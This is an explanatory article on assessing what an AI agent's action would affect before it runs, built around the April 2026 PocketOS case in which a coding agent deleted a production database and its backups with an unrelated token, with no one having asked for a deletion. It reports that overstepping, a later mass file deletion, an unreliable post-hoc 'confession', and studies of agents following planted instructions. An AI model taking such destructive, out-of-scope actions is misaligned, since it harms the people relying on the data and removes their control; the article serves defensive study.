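# Assessing the downstream impact of AI agent actions before they are taken

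## What is impact assessment before an agent acts, and why is it needed?

Impact assessment for AI agents means working out what an action would affect before the action runs. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools that can change real systems, for example by editing files, running commands, altering databases or restarting services. Most of these systems support others, so a change that looks local can break something nobody asked the agent to touch. The agent itself can make the assessment, or the people and software supervising it can. The assessment ends in a decision to go ahead, do something safer, or ask a person.

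Engineers checked their own changes this way long before agents existed. An incident at a small software company in April 2026 shows what can happen when an agent acts without such checks.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, which hosts companies' applications and data. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

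The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted the next day. The agent was working in staging, where developers try out changes on a copy of production, the live system that customers use. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login detail did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of disk storage. To do this, it used an API token, a string that works as a password between programs, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could also delete production storage. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier, and the request required no confirmation.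 Within nine seconds, it had deleted the production database and the volume-level backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

A few days later, Railway published its own statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it on a production volume, and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. The two accounts differ on the token and the backups. Crane writes that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's own token-creation flow steered people towards the broadest one. Crane believed that the recent backups no longer existed, whereas Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway keeps separate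 disaster backups off-site. Both writers put much of the blame on the token's permissions. Because each has an interest in who is blamed, the points they agree on are the most reliable.

Some press reports, including Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), describe an outage of more than 30 hours. The number seems to come from Crane's post, but Crane wrote that 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By the time he finished the post, PocketOS was running again from a three-month-old backup. His customers could use the software, but every reservation and sign-up from those three months was missing. Rental desks had no record of the people arriving to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

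PocketOS most likely lost its recent data for about two days and then got it back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying on the Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of learning about the problem, and Cooper confirmed the timing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of the past few months, but its article covers the months-old restore point and does not mention Railway's later recovery, so it probably describes the position on Saturday. The claim that nothing was missing relies on Railway's account, though Crane's public thanks are consistent with it.

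### What a check would have turned up

The request that deleted the database contained an opaque identifier beginning `3d2c42fb` and no word such as "production". An agent or human reviewer who looked only at the request could not have known what it would affect. That information was available elsewhere, and most of it was easy to get.

- Which environments used the volume? Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how a staging task ended at a production volume. Perhaps the two environments shared it, or perhaps the agent had the wrong identifier. Looking up which services were attached to the volume would have exposed the mistake in either case.
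- Where did the backups lie? Crane himself quotes the line in Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups."
- Could anyone undo the deletion? In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and Railway stated this in its API documentation.
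- Who relied on the data? No hosting provider's manual could answer this one. New bookings arriving in the database would have been a strong hint that live businesses stood behind it, but the sure way to find out was to ask Crane.

The first three checks only read information, so they carry almost no risk, and each would have given the agent a good reason to stop. The agent might still have gone ahead even with the right facts, and a single incident can't show how often agents do that.

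After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it produced what he calls a written confession. In it, the agent says that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, did not verify this, and did not read Railway's documentation. These omissions closely match the checks above. The text is much weaker evidence than the testimony Crane takes it for, because a language model asked such a question generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which by then included the disaster and an angry customer. The answer may be correct, but it does not necessarily describe the process that led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details for much the same reason. A log of the agent's tool calls would be a better test of some of the claims, since it would show whether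 the agent had opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request.

The confession quotes a safety rule against destructive git commands (git is the program developers use to track versions of their code), and Crane writes that this wording is consistent with the instructions Cursor gives its agents. Whatever its origin, the rule, read literally, does not cover a deletion request to a hosting provider. Any list of forbidden commands will have gaps like this, because many different commands can cause the same harm. Assessing an action by its effects avoids depending on such a list.

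### The basic terms

A language model can delete something only by writing a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. The oversight layer is the software and people that can inspect, hold or block an action before it is carried out. At PocketOS, the tool call was an instruction to run a command, and the text of that command contained the deletion. An oversight layer that registered only that the agent was asking to run a command would have missed the deletion.

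The target is the object that an action changes directly, such as a file, a table, a volume or a service. A downstream system is one that needs the target, directly or through other systems. In the PocketOS case the target was one volume, and a rough map of what lay downstream looks like this, with arrows running from the target towards the systems that need it:

```
volume --> production database --> PocketOS software --> rental desks
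volume --> volume-level backups
production database --> matching of customer accounts to billing
```

The last line comes from a side effect that Crane describes. After he restored the old backup, the payment company Stripe kept billing his newest customers, even though they had no accounts in the restored database. He expected the clean-up to take weeks.

An action's blast radius is everything it could harm, including both its target and downstream systems. The number of objects an action touches is a poor guide to its blast radius. If an agent changes the address of the company's database in a shared settings file, it edits only one line, but every program that reads the file may stop working. Deleting a thousand temporary files that no program will open again harms nothing. Because blast radius includes harm that could have happened, a lucky recovery afterwards does not reduce it.

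Scope is the set of objects and kinds of change that the user authorised. It is easy to confuse with permission, which is what the agent's credentials allow. If a user asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake in one report, and the agent's account can edit every report in the folder, rewriting the other reports is within its permissions but outside its scope. The agent's token also permitted the PocketOS deletion, which was outside the scope of its task. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly as it would one from a routine deployment script, since a valid token contains no information about what the user asked for.

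An agent can also cause harm while staying in scope. Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a column in a shared table, and it does. That night, a billing program can't find the column under its old name and sends no invoices. The user authorised the change without knowing what depended on the column, and only checking those dependencies beforehand would have caught the problem.

Reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can restore the earlier state, and how much effort or money that takes. It varies separately from blast radius. An email to the wrong person affects one object and may break no system, but the sender can't undo the disclosure once the recipient has read it. Restarting a busy service can interrupt thousands of users for a minute and have no lasting effect.

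Reversibility also depends on the route an action takes. Until that week, Railway allowed 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but no time to cancel one made through the API. (Railway has since given API deletions a two-day grace period too, as staff told a customer, sungkhum, who raised the matter in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*) Reversibility also has to be judged on what people know beforehand. The PocketOS data turned out to be recoverable, but PocketOS did not know this on Friday, and Railway could not confirm it for more than a day. An agent that had read the documentation would have classed the deletion as permanent, which would have been the right call given what anyone outside Railway could find out.

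### The order of the work

These ideas fit together into a sequence of five steps, each of which uses the result of the one before.

1. Map the dependencies. The agent or the oversight layer finds out what needs the target and draws up a dependency graph, a map whose nodes are systems and whose arrows show which systems need which. For PocketOS, even the three lines above would have been enough.
2. Estimate the spread. An arrow on the map shows that an effect could travel, and the next task is to judge how likely it is to do so and how much harm it would cause. The name for this travel from the target to downstream systems is propagation. Some dependencies absorb a fault, as when a program keeps its own copy of the data it needs. A database whose only storage has disappeared cannot.
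3. Preview the effects. Where the tools allow it, a dry run reports what an action would change without changing it. Railway already had something close to this in its dashboard, where changes wait in a reviewable list until the user deploys them. The agent's direct request to the API went around it.
4. Decide. The choices are to act, to rework the action into something safer, or to escalate, which means holding the action and passing the decision to a person. Reworking sends the new version back to the first step, since it may have a different target. Asking Crane about the mismatched credential would have cost a few minutes of his time.
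5. Watch. Once the action has run, someone or something looks for damage that the earlier steps missed, while there is still time to undo it.

Not every action needs all five. Reading a file changes nothing, and an agent that drew a dependency graph before each read would take far longer to finish its work. The effort should grow with the possible harm and how hard that harm would be to undo.

The main argument against relying on the last step alone, watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong, is that agents act too fast. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a later case in which an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that pace, nobody can read an alert, understand it and react in time to save much. Crane was quick by ordinary standards, and contacted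 Railway's leadership within ten minutes of the deletion. That would have been soon enough with a 48-hour grace period, but without one he was already too late.

The first step is especially important because the later steps depend on the map it produces. If the map omits a system, the estimate of how far the effects spread will omit it too, a reviewer who sees only the map will have no reason to ask about it, and nobody will know to monitor it afterwards.

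## How can an agent find out what depends on the system it is about to change?

Software engineers call this work change impact analysis. In their 1996 book *Software Change Impact Analysis*, Shawn Bohner and Robert Arnold defined it as either "identifying the potential consequences of a change" or estimating what else someone has to modify to complete the change. An agent about to alter a table mostly needs the first, to learn which systems the change might harm. Researchers mostly measure the second, because a project's history records which code developers edited but seldom what broke.

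An agent can use three methods to find out what depends on a system, and it often needs all of them. Traceability analysis follows links that people have recorded between requirements, designs, code and tests. Dependency analysis follows links in the system itself, such as one function calling another. Engineers also rely on expert judgement, which usually means asking someone who knows the system.

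### The column-rename example

Take the earlier case of an agent renaming a column in a shared table, and suppose the table holds a company's customer details. Billing reads the table, and so does a program that produces a nightly report. An invoice mailer needs billing, and a partner company's export needs the report. The dependency graph looks like this:

```
customer table --> billing --> invoice mailer
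customer table --> nightly report --> partner company's export
```

The mailer and the export never open the customer table. An agent that looked only for programs reading the table would find two of the four downstream systems and would miss the one that another company relies on.

### Where the arrows come from

An agent rarely gets such a diagram ready-made. It has to piece one together from records that people kept for other purposes.

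The agent can start by searching the code for the column's name, checking which files import which, or building a call graph, a map of which functions call which. This finds billing if billing's query contains the column name. It fails when a program determines what to use only while running, for example by assembling a query from fragments. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) describes a small Java program that loads a class whose name is not fixed in the code. The analysis tool OPAL misses the resulting call.

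Such gaps can be large. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) compared the call graphs that 13 analysis tools produced for 1,000 Android apps with the methods that executed when each app ran on random input for five minutes. On average, the graphs lacked 61% of the executed methods. Much of the gap came from methods that the Android framework calls, because those calls do not appear in the app's own code. Server software may rely less on such frameworks, so the figure may not apply to it. Whatever the software, a code search also covers only the repositories the agent can open, which do not include the partner company's code.

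Infrastructure definitions are files in which engineers declare the servers, databases and networks they want. They can show that the billing system connects to the customer database, but usually not which columns it reads, and they omit anything someone set up by hand. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) points out that documentation and deployment files capture the intended interactions but may miss retries, fallbacks and background jobs. Many companies also keep a configuration management database, an inventory of systems with their owners and relationships. It is often the easiest place to find out whom to ask, but it goes out of date whenever someone changes a system without updating the inventory.

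Recorded traffic shows which services have communicated with each other. In distributed tracing, each request carries an identifier from service to service, and software collects the records. Services without the tracing library leave gaps in those records. Other tools watch network connections instead and need no changes to the services. *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these network tools on three test applications of 12 to 29 services. On a simple network, every link the tools reported was real, and they found between 52% and 100% of the links that existed. The same applications were then run on a network whose gateway rewrites addresses, as cloud networks commonly do. Two tools found no links. A third found at most 19% of them, and most of the links it reported were wrong. Only Ripple, the researchers' own tool, did as well as before.

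Even a perfect tool can't detect a link that carries no traffic during the recording. On one of the test applications, no tool found more than 79% of the links, partly because some services never exchanged data during the experiment. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports recovering all 32 links among 20 services from three minutes of observation, on a testbed that its authors built and kept under steady load. They say they have no evidence about code paths that run rarely. In the rename example, three minutes of recording in the afternoon would catch billing but miss the nightly report and the export behind it.

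For a database change, the access log may be the best single source because it can list every account that read the table, including undocumented ones. But many databases don't log reads unless an administrator turns this on, and a 30-day log may not include a job that runs once a year. The invoice mailer would not appear either, since it never reads the table.

An agent can also ask system owners, who may remember an agreement with a partner company that no technical record shows. It helps to ask the owner of each system on the map as well as the owner of the target. The database team may never have heard of the partner's export, but whoever looks after the nightly report probably gets a complaint each time it arrives late.

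### Following the arrows

Once the agent has a graph, finding everything downstream is a routine calculation. A breadth-first search visits the systems one step from the target, then those two steps away, and so on:

1. Put the target in a queue and record it at distance 0.
2. Take the first system out of the queue and look up every system that needs it.
3. For each of these that has no record yet, write down its distance (one more than the current system's), its owner, its environment and the system that led to it. Add it to the end of the queue.
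4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

For the column rename, the search produces this list (the owners are invented too):

| System | Distance | Reached through | Owner | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer table | 0 | (target) | Data team | Production |
| Billing | 1 | Customer table | Finance | Production |
| Nightly report | 1 | Customer table | Analytics | Production |
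| Invoice mailer | 2 | Billing | Finance | Production |
| Partner company's export | 2 | Nightly report | Partner company | Outside the company |

Checking for an existing record in step 3 prevents an endless search when two systems depend on each other. The owner column lists people the agent can ask. The environment column would expose a mistake like the one at PocketOS, where a staging task reached a production volume. Distance does not reliably indicate the severity of the impact, since a system two steps away can be harmed more than one next to the target.

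The search takes O(V + E) time, where V is the number of systems reached and E is the number of arrows leaving them, because it queues each system once and follows each arrow once. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) describes traces from Alibaba with more than 17,000 microservices and from Meta with 18,500 active services. A program can search a graph of that size in well under a second if the graph is already in memory. If the agent has to send a separate one-second query for each system, 17,000 systems take almost five hours. Building the graph can also be slow. The tools that Samhi and colleagues tested built a call graph within an hour for only 58% of the apps, on average.

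Code lists what a program needs, so a graph drawn straight from code usually points from the program to its dependencies. *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025), for instance, draws an arrow from each service to the services it calls. To find what depends on billing, an agent has to follow these arrows backwards, because the arrows leading out of billing point to the services billing needs. This works in most cases, but it can miss a service that relies on data another service sends it. When a pricing service sends its figures to an analytics service, for example, the arrow points from pricing to analytics, even though analytics depends on pricing. Traffic shows that two systems are connected, but the agent still has to work out which one would be harmed if the other changed.

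### How accurate are the results?

Two numbers measure the quality of a list of affected systems. Let E be the estimated set, which the search returned, and A the set the change actually affects.

```
precision = |E ∩ A| / |E|     (how much of the list is right)
recall    = |E ∩ A| / |A|     (how much of the truth is on the list)
```

Suppose renaming the column would affect all four downstream systems. The agent's code search returns billing, the nightly report and an old import script that no longer runs. Two of the three entries are right, so precision is 67%. Two of the four affected systems are on the list, so recall is 50%. For an agent, missing an affected system is much worse than listing an unaffected one, because it takes a minute to rule out the dead script, but nobody will think about the mailer until the invoices fail to arrive.

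The best recent measurements concern code inside a single project. *From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, tested analysis techniques on 100 bug fixes from open-source Java projects. It gave each technique one function that the developers had edited and counted how many of the other edited functions the technique found. The study's own system, RIPPLE (unrelated to the network tool), first collects a broad set of candidate functions, using code dependencies and records of which functions developers had changed together. A language model then reads the bug report, plans the fix, and picks out the functions that the plan would affect. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026), a preprint, used 263 fixes from similar projects, with edits labelled by hand as either the original fix or a consequence of it. Its system, katIA,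 builds a list of affected code by following direct links, then uses a language model to correct the list.

| Method | Study | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past changes only | Yadavally and Nguyen | 4.9% | 17.1% |
| Code dependencies only | Yadavally and Nguyen | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| RIPPLE with GPT-4o, strict | Yadavally and Nguyen | 28.2% | 36.3% |
| RIPPLE with GPT-4o, inclusive | Yadavally and Nguyen | 17.5% | 51.3% |
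| Direct code links only | Stengg and colleagues | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| katIA with three Gemini 2.5 Flash agents | Stengg and colleagues | 37.8% | 38.0% |

RIPPLE runs the model several times. Its strict version keeps only the functions that appear in all the answers, and its inclusive version keeps every function that appears in at least one.

In both studies, the language model made the lists more precise, but the best-balanced system still missed more than 60% of the affected code. RIPPLE's broad initial list contained 76.8% of the right functions before the model filtered it, and 36.3% after strict filtering. That loss may be acceptable to a developer who wants a short list of places to edit, but an agent checking for possible harm would do better to keep the long list and spend time ruling out items on it.

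Following dependencies had a recall of 64.7% in Yadavally and Nguyen's study and 24.9% in the katIA study, probably because the tests were designed differently. Yadavally and Nguyen started each search from the edited function with the most links to the other edited functions, which favours any method that follows links. They also followed some indirect links, which katIA's first step ignores, and their dataset left out newly added code, for which that step returns an empty list. Their figure therefore likely overstates the method's recall.

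The agent needs to find code that depends on the change, but these scores are also limited by being based on the code that developers edited. A function that depends on the change but needed no edit therefore counts as a false alarm. The right answers are also uncertain. When three experienced programmers labelled the same 100 fixes for Stengg and colleagues, the labels from any two of them overlapped by only 56% on average.

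Without a dependency search to start from, language models did much worse. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with simple prompts in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was zero, so for at least half of the changes the models did not correctly name any affected piece of code. Models seem to do far better when everything relevant fits in the prompt. In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025), which used written requirements instead of code, GPT-4o found 85.7% of the affected requirements, and 95.8% when the prompt included background knowledge about the field.

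None of these tests used a 2026 frontier model that could open files and run searches for itself. Such an agent might score much higher, but it would still need access to the code, logs and people that could reveal the missing dependencies.

### A tool in use: Harness's Blast Radius Agent

Companies have begun to sell this kind of analysis. Harness, which makes software testing and release tools, released its Blast Radius Agent in beta in August 2026 and made it generally available that November, according to Harness' *Infrastructure release notes* (2026). The agent works with Terraform and OpenTofu, two programs that read infrastructure definitions and produce a plan of the changes they would make.

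Harness' product documentation, *IaCM Blast Radius Agent*, describes a step that runs after an infrastructure plan is generated and before anyone applies it. The step combines an analysis of the dependencies between resources with a language model's reasoning. It gives the whole plan a risk score from 1 to 10, where 7 and above counts as high, and briefly explains the main risks. An engineer can select a resource on a graph to see what is up to three links upstream or downstream of it. Other steps can use the score, so a team can require a person's approval above a threshold it chooses.

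The documentation gives no precision or recall figures, and there appears to be no independent test, so for now a low score is weak evidence that a change is safe.

The tool would also miss the column rename, because an agent would normally make that change with a database command that never appears in a Terraform plan. Harness' *Get Ship Done* (2026) describes a separate feature for database changes, in which an AI agent checks each change for patterns that often cause outages, then clears it or sends it to a human reviewer. That might well catch a column rename, since renames are a familiar cause of trouble, but recognising a risky pattern does not reveal that a partner company relies on the nightly report.

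### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the agent searches for users of the customer table and gets an empty list. This may mean that nobody uses the table, or that the search failed without an error message, perhaps because the agent mistyped the table's name or its account lacks permission to view other teams' systems. The two network tools that found nothing behind the address-rewriting gateway missed many links between applications. Software that reports dependencies should therefore distinguish "searched and found none" from "could not search", and in the second case an agent should treat the dependencies as unknown.

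An agent can test the search simply by checking that the results include a dependency it already knows about. If it has seen billing's query against the customer table, but billing is missing from the results, something is wrong with the search.

A search can also miss dependencies because the graph is out of date. *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* proposes rebuilding the graph automatically from recorded activity each time developers commit new code. This keeps the graph close to the running system, but it can't add users who never appear in the recordings, who may include an analyst who connected a spreadsheet to the customer table two years ago and told nobody.

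Shared credentials also hide users. If five programs log in to the database as `reporting`, the access log lists them all as one user. An agent that traces the account to the nightly report may stop there and miss the other four. Shared storage can leave no trace at all, because two systems can keep their data on the same disk without ever exchanging a message. PocketOS's backups depended on the deleted volume in this way. To find such links, the agent has to check what else is stored on the disk or uses the account, as well as what calls the service.

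An agent can roughly estimate how many dependent programs it has missed by comparing two sources. Suppose a code search finds six programs that read a table and the access log shows five, with three on both lists. The log contains half of the programs that the code search found. If it also contains half of all the programs that read the table, there are about ten in total. The two lists together contain eight, so about two are missing from both. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate assumes that the sources miss programs independently, but in practice both tend to miss the same obscure ones, so the real number is probably higher.

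The agent should report these gaps together with the map. For the column rename, it might write that it searched the company's own repositories and 30 days of access logs, that it could not view the partner's systems, and that it does not know how many programs share the `reporting` account. The reviewer then knows what still needs checking. If the agent writes only "no other dependencies found", the reviewer may assume that it looked everywhere.

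What the agent does next depends on how bad a missed dependency could be. If the change is easy to reverse and a short failure would hurt nobody, it can reasonably go ahead with an incomplete map. Otherwise it should fill the gaps that are quick to fill, often by asking an owner, and look for a version of the change that is safe even for users it has not found. For the rename, it could add the new column name and keep the old one working. Billing, the report and the analyst's spreadsheet would continue to work, and the company could remove the old name once nothing had read it for a full billing cycle. Some changes, such as deleting a volume, have no safe version. The agent should then assume it has missed an important dependency and hand the decision to a person, along with a list of what it could not check.

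## How likely is an effect to spread, and how much harm would it do?

The dependency graph for the column rename lists four systems that might break. It doesn't show which of them probably will, or how much that would matter. To estimate this, an agent can put a probability on each arrow, meaning the chance that a failure passes along it, and give each system a loss, meaning what its failure would cost. The expected loss of the action adds these up over every system on the map:

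```
expected loss = sum of (probability that a system fails × loss if it fails)
```

This is the average cost the company would pay if it could make the same change many times over.

### The column rename in numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the rename breaks billing with probability 0.2 and the nightly report with probability 0.5. If billing fails, the invoice mailer fails with probability 0.8. If the report fails, the partner company's export fails with probability 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the chance that a failure reaches the end of that path.

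| System | Probability of failure | Loss if it fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.2 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Nightly report | 0.5 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Invoice mailer | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | $10,000 | $1,600 |
| Partner company's export | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | | $16,100 |

Billing and the report contribute $4,500 to the total. The mailer and the export contribute $11,600, or 72%, and an agent that checked only the programs that read the table would miss all of it. Most of that $11,600 comes from effects that spread through the report, which has the lowest cost of any system on the list. If the agent asked the analytics team about losing the report for a night, they could truthfully answer that it would hardly matter.

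Engineers used this kind of model long before AI agents existed. *Software Architecture Metrics* (2019), a literature review, describes research that put the probabilities of a change spreading between software components into a matrix, so that an architect could judge the cost of maintenance at a glance. Some of this research also considered how likely one component is to send the other a message at all. That likelihood matters for the export too, since a broken report can't harm it on a night when it doesn't run.

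*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that uses a similar sum to check repairs proposed by a language model before they run on a live service. GuardedAct weights each service by its traffic instead of by money. It replays the last five minutes of measurements in a simplified copy of the services, applies the repair there and simulates the next 60 seconds. Its "probability" of failure is the share of that time in which a service is much slower or returns many more errors than before. In tests with five kinds of fault on one demonstration application, repairs damaged 5.2% of the services that had been healthy, compared with 25.6% when the model's repairs ran unchecked. GuardedAct also passed 35% of actions to a person, so the estimate alone does not explain the improvement.

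Traffic is easy to measure but can be a poor substitute for loss. The partner's export is the most expensive system on the map, but it runs only once a night, so its weight would be close to zero and a 60-second simulation would probably never reach it. GuardedAct also ignores services more than three steps from the target, because a pilot study found that they contributed less than 2% of the total degradation. This suggests that effects often fade with distance, but the figure covers slow and failing requests, which may have little to do with cost.

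### Systems with more than one cause

Each system in the example has only one arrow leading into it. Suppose managers also use a dashboard that needs both billing and the report. For a system with several upstream causes, let P be the probability that a cause has failed and q the probability that its failure passes on. If the causes are independent, then:

```
P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − P1·q1) × (1 − P2·q2) × ... × (1 − Pn·qn)
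```

Each bracket is the chance that one cause does not make the system fail, so the product is the chance that none of them does. If the dashboard always fails when either billing or the report fails, its probability of failure is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Adding the two failure probabilities, 0.2 and 0.5, would give 0.7, which is too high because it double-counts the cases where both fail.

The formula overstates the risk when upstream failures tend to occur together. Suppose billing and the report use the same database library, and any rename that breaks billing also breaks the report. The dashboard then fails exactly when the report does, so its probability of failing is 0.5.

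For a system with a spare, assuming independence has the opposite effect: it understates the risk. Suppose a company can produce invoices from either its main database or a backup, and each has a 10% chance of being lost. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If both copies are on the same volume, that chance may be as high as 10%. PocketOS's database and volume-level backups were on the same volume.

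The model also understates the risk when the graph leaves out a common cause. Say the rename has a 10% chance of locking the whole database, which would stop both billing and the report, whatever column names they use. The probability of failure rises from 0.2 to 0.28 for billing and from 0.5 to 0.55 for the report, and the expected loss rises from $16,100 to $19,390. Refining the numbers on the existing arrows would not reveal this $3,290 difference, because none of those arrows represents the lock.

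*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of language-model agents answered questions that required information from several documents. An error in a single agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error in the input that the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The sizes of these drops may not carry over to databases, but the comparison shows why an agent should look for shared inputs, accounts and disks before it multiplies probabilities.

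### Graphs with loops

In a graph without loops, an agent can start at the target and work outwards, calculating each system's probability once it has those of all its causes. A loop makes this impossible. If billing needs a payment service and the payment service needs billing, each probability depends on the other. Simulation gets around this:

1. Mark the target as failed.
2. For each arrow leaving a newly failed system, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the arrow's probability, mark the system at the other end as failed.
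3. Repeat step 2 until no new system fails, then add up the losses of the failed downstream systems.
4. Do all of this 10,000 times and take the average.

A system can fail only once per run, so a loop in the graph can't keep a run going forever. In the rename example, "failed" for the table just means the column has its new name. The random draws are still independent, so a shared dependency such as the database library needs its own node in the graph.

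Another approach is to treat each round of activity as a separate layer of the graph. Yu and colleagues do this for agents that send work back and forth. An agent that acts three times appears three times, and every arrow points forward in time.

Simulation also shows how the outcomes vary. In the original four-system example, nothing would break in about 40% of runs, about 20% of runs would cost at least $51,000, and none would cost exactly $16,100.

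### Rare, very large losses

A storage clean-up might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the company's only copy of its customer records, which would cost $50 million. Its expected loss is $5,000, less than a third of the rename's. But the clean-up could put the company out of business, while the rename can cost at most $81,000, if all four systems fail.

Very small probabilities are also the hardest to estimate. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the clean-up's expected loss is $50,000. Simulation is little help, because even if it correctly gives a disaster a 1 in 10,000 chance, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 runs will not include it.

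Failures that occur together make large losses more likely without changing the average loss. If billing and the report share the database library, the rename's expected loss is still $16,100, but the chance that all four systems fail rises from 3.2% to 6.4%.

For these reasons, an agent needs a limit on the worst case as well as the average. The simplest way to calculate the worst case is to assume that everything downstream fails. *Recursive Governance* (2026) does this for networks of agents. It defines a failed agent's blast radius as every agent downstream of it and blocks them all. This requires no probabilities, but in a company where most systems are connected, it would make even minor changes look disastrous.

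*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget instead. Each resource gets a blast-radius value between 0 and 1 when the system is set up, and each agent gets a ceiling on its total. The software deducts from the agent's budget before each action runs, so a series of small actions can't add up to more than the ceiling. An agent that delegates work can't pass on a larger budget than it has. But the limit is only as accurate as the values assigned to the resources. If nobody knew that the partner's export relied on the nightly report, the report's value would probably be far too low.

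### DamageFlow's Blast Radius Score

Much of the harm that agents do is hard to price in dollars. DamageFlow, a benchmark presented in *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* on the website of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives it a score instead. The Blast Radius Score has four components:

- how sensitive the affected resource is
- how serious the action is
- how far the effect propagates
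- how much recovery would cost.

DamageFlow tests agents that encounter malicious instructions while using sandboxed email, documents, code repositories and a tool registry. It compares these systems before and after the agent acts, so the score reflects what the agent changed rather than how it described its work.

In an 80-scenario pilot, two agents both had an attack-success rate of 20%, but one's Blast Radius Score was 89 times the other's. A test that only counted successful attacks would have rated them equal. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) makes the same objection to pass-or-fail results and proposes a graded severity scale.

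The 89-fold difference is a good reason to measure harm, but the exact figure means little. Twenty per cent of 80 scenarios is 16, so each agent had at most 16 successful attacks, and one or two very destructive actions could account for most of the gap. The ratio also depends on how the score weights its components, so a score 89 times as high need not mean 89 times as much harm. The published abstract gives neither the weights nor a margin of error.

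The score measures harm that has already occurred, or that a safeguard stopped as the agent tried to cause it, so an agent would have to predict the resulting state to use the score before acting. The score also counts only unauthorised effects, so the column rename might score zero even if it stopped the company from sending any invoices that month.

### When the downstream systems are agents

The discussion so far has assumed that a system that fails stops working. An agent may instead respond to a failure by doing something else, which can cause new harm.

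OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included "Cascading Failures" in its list for AI agents in December 2025. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, describes the category as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and grows more harmful through their actions. In its example, an agent that monitors a network mistakes normal traffic for an attack, and other agents accept the alert and shut down services in response. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists rapid spread and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions among the symptoms.

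The danger is plausible, but these accounts offer little evidence of how common it is. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announces the list, gives a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten categories, but not for this one.

**Retries.** A conventional billing program that can't find a column usually reports an error and stops, but a billing agent might try again in a different way. If each attempt has a 10% chance of doing harm, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent attempts will do harm. The agent might recreate the missing column and leave it empty, so that the error disappears and the mailer sends invoices without customer names. The original graph would not include the effects of this new action. Retries can also overload a struggling service. If three agents in a chain each make three attempts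 for every request they receive, one request becomes 27 at the end of the chain.

Errors can spread between agents because agents often treat each other's output as fact. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data migration in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even in some groups that included a reviewer.

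How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a manager agent coordinates workers, an error planted in the manager reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other.

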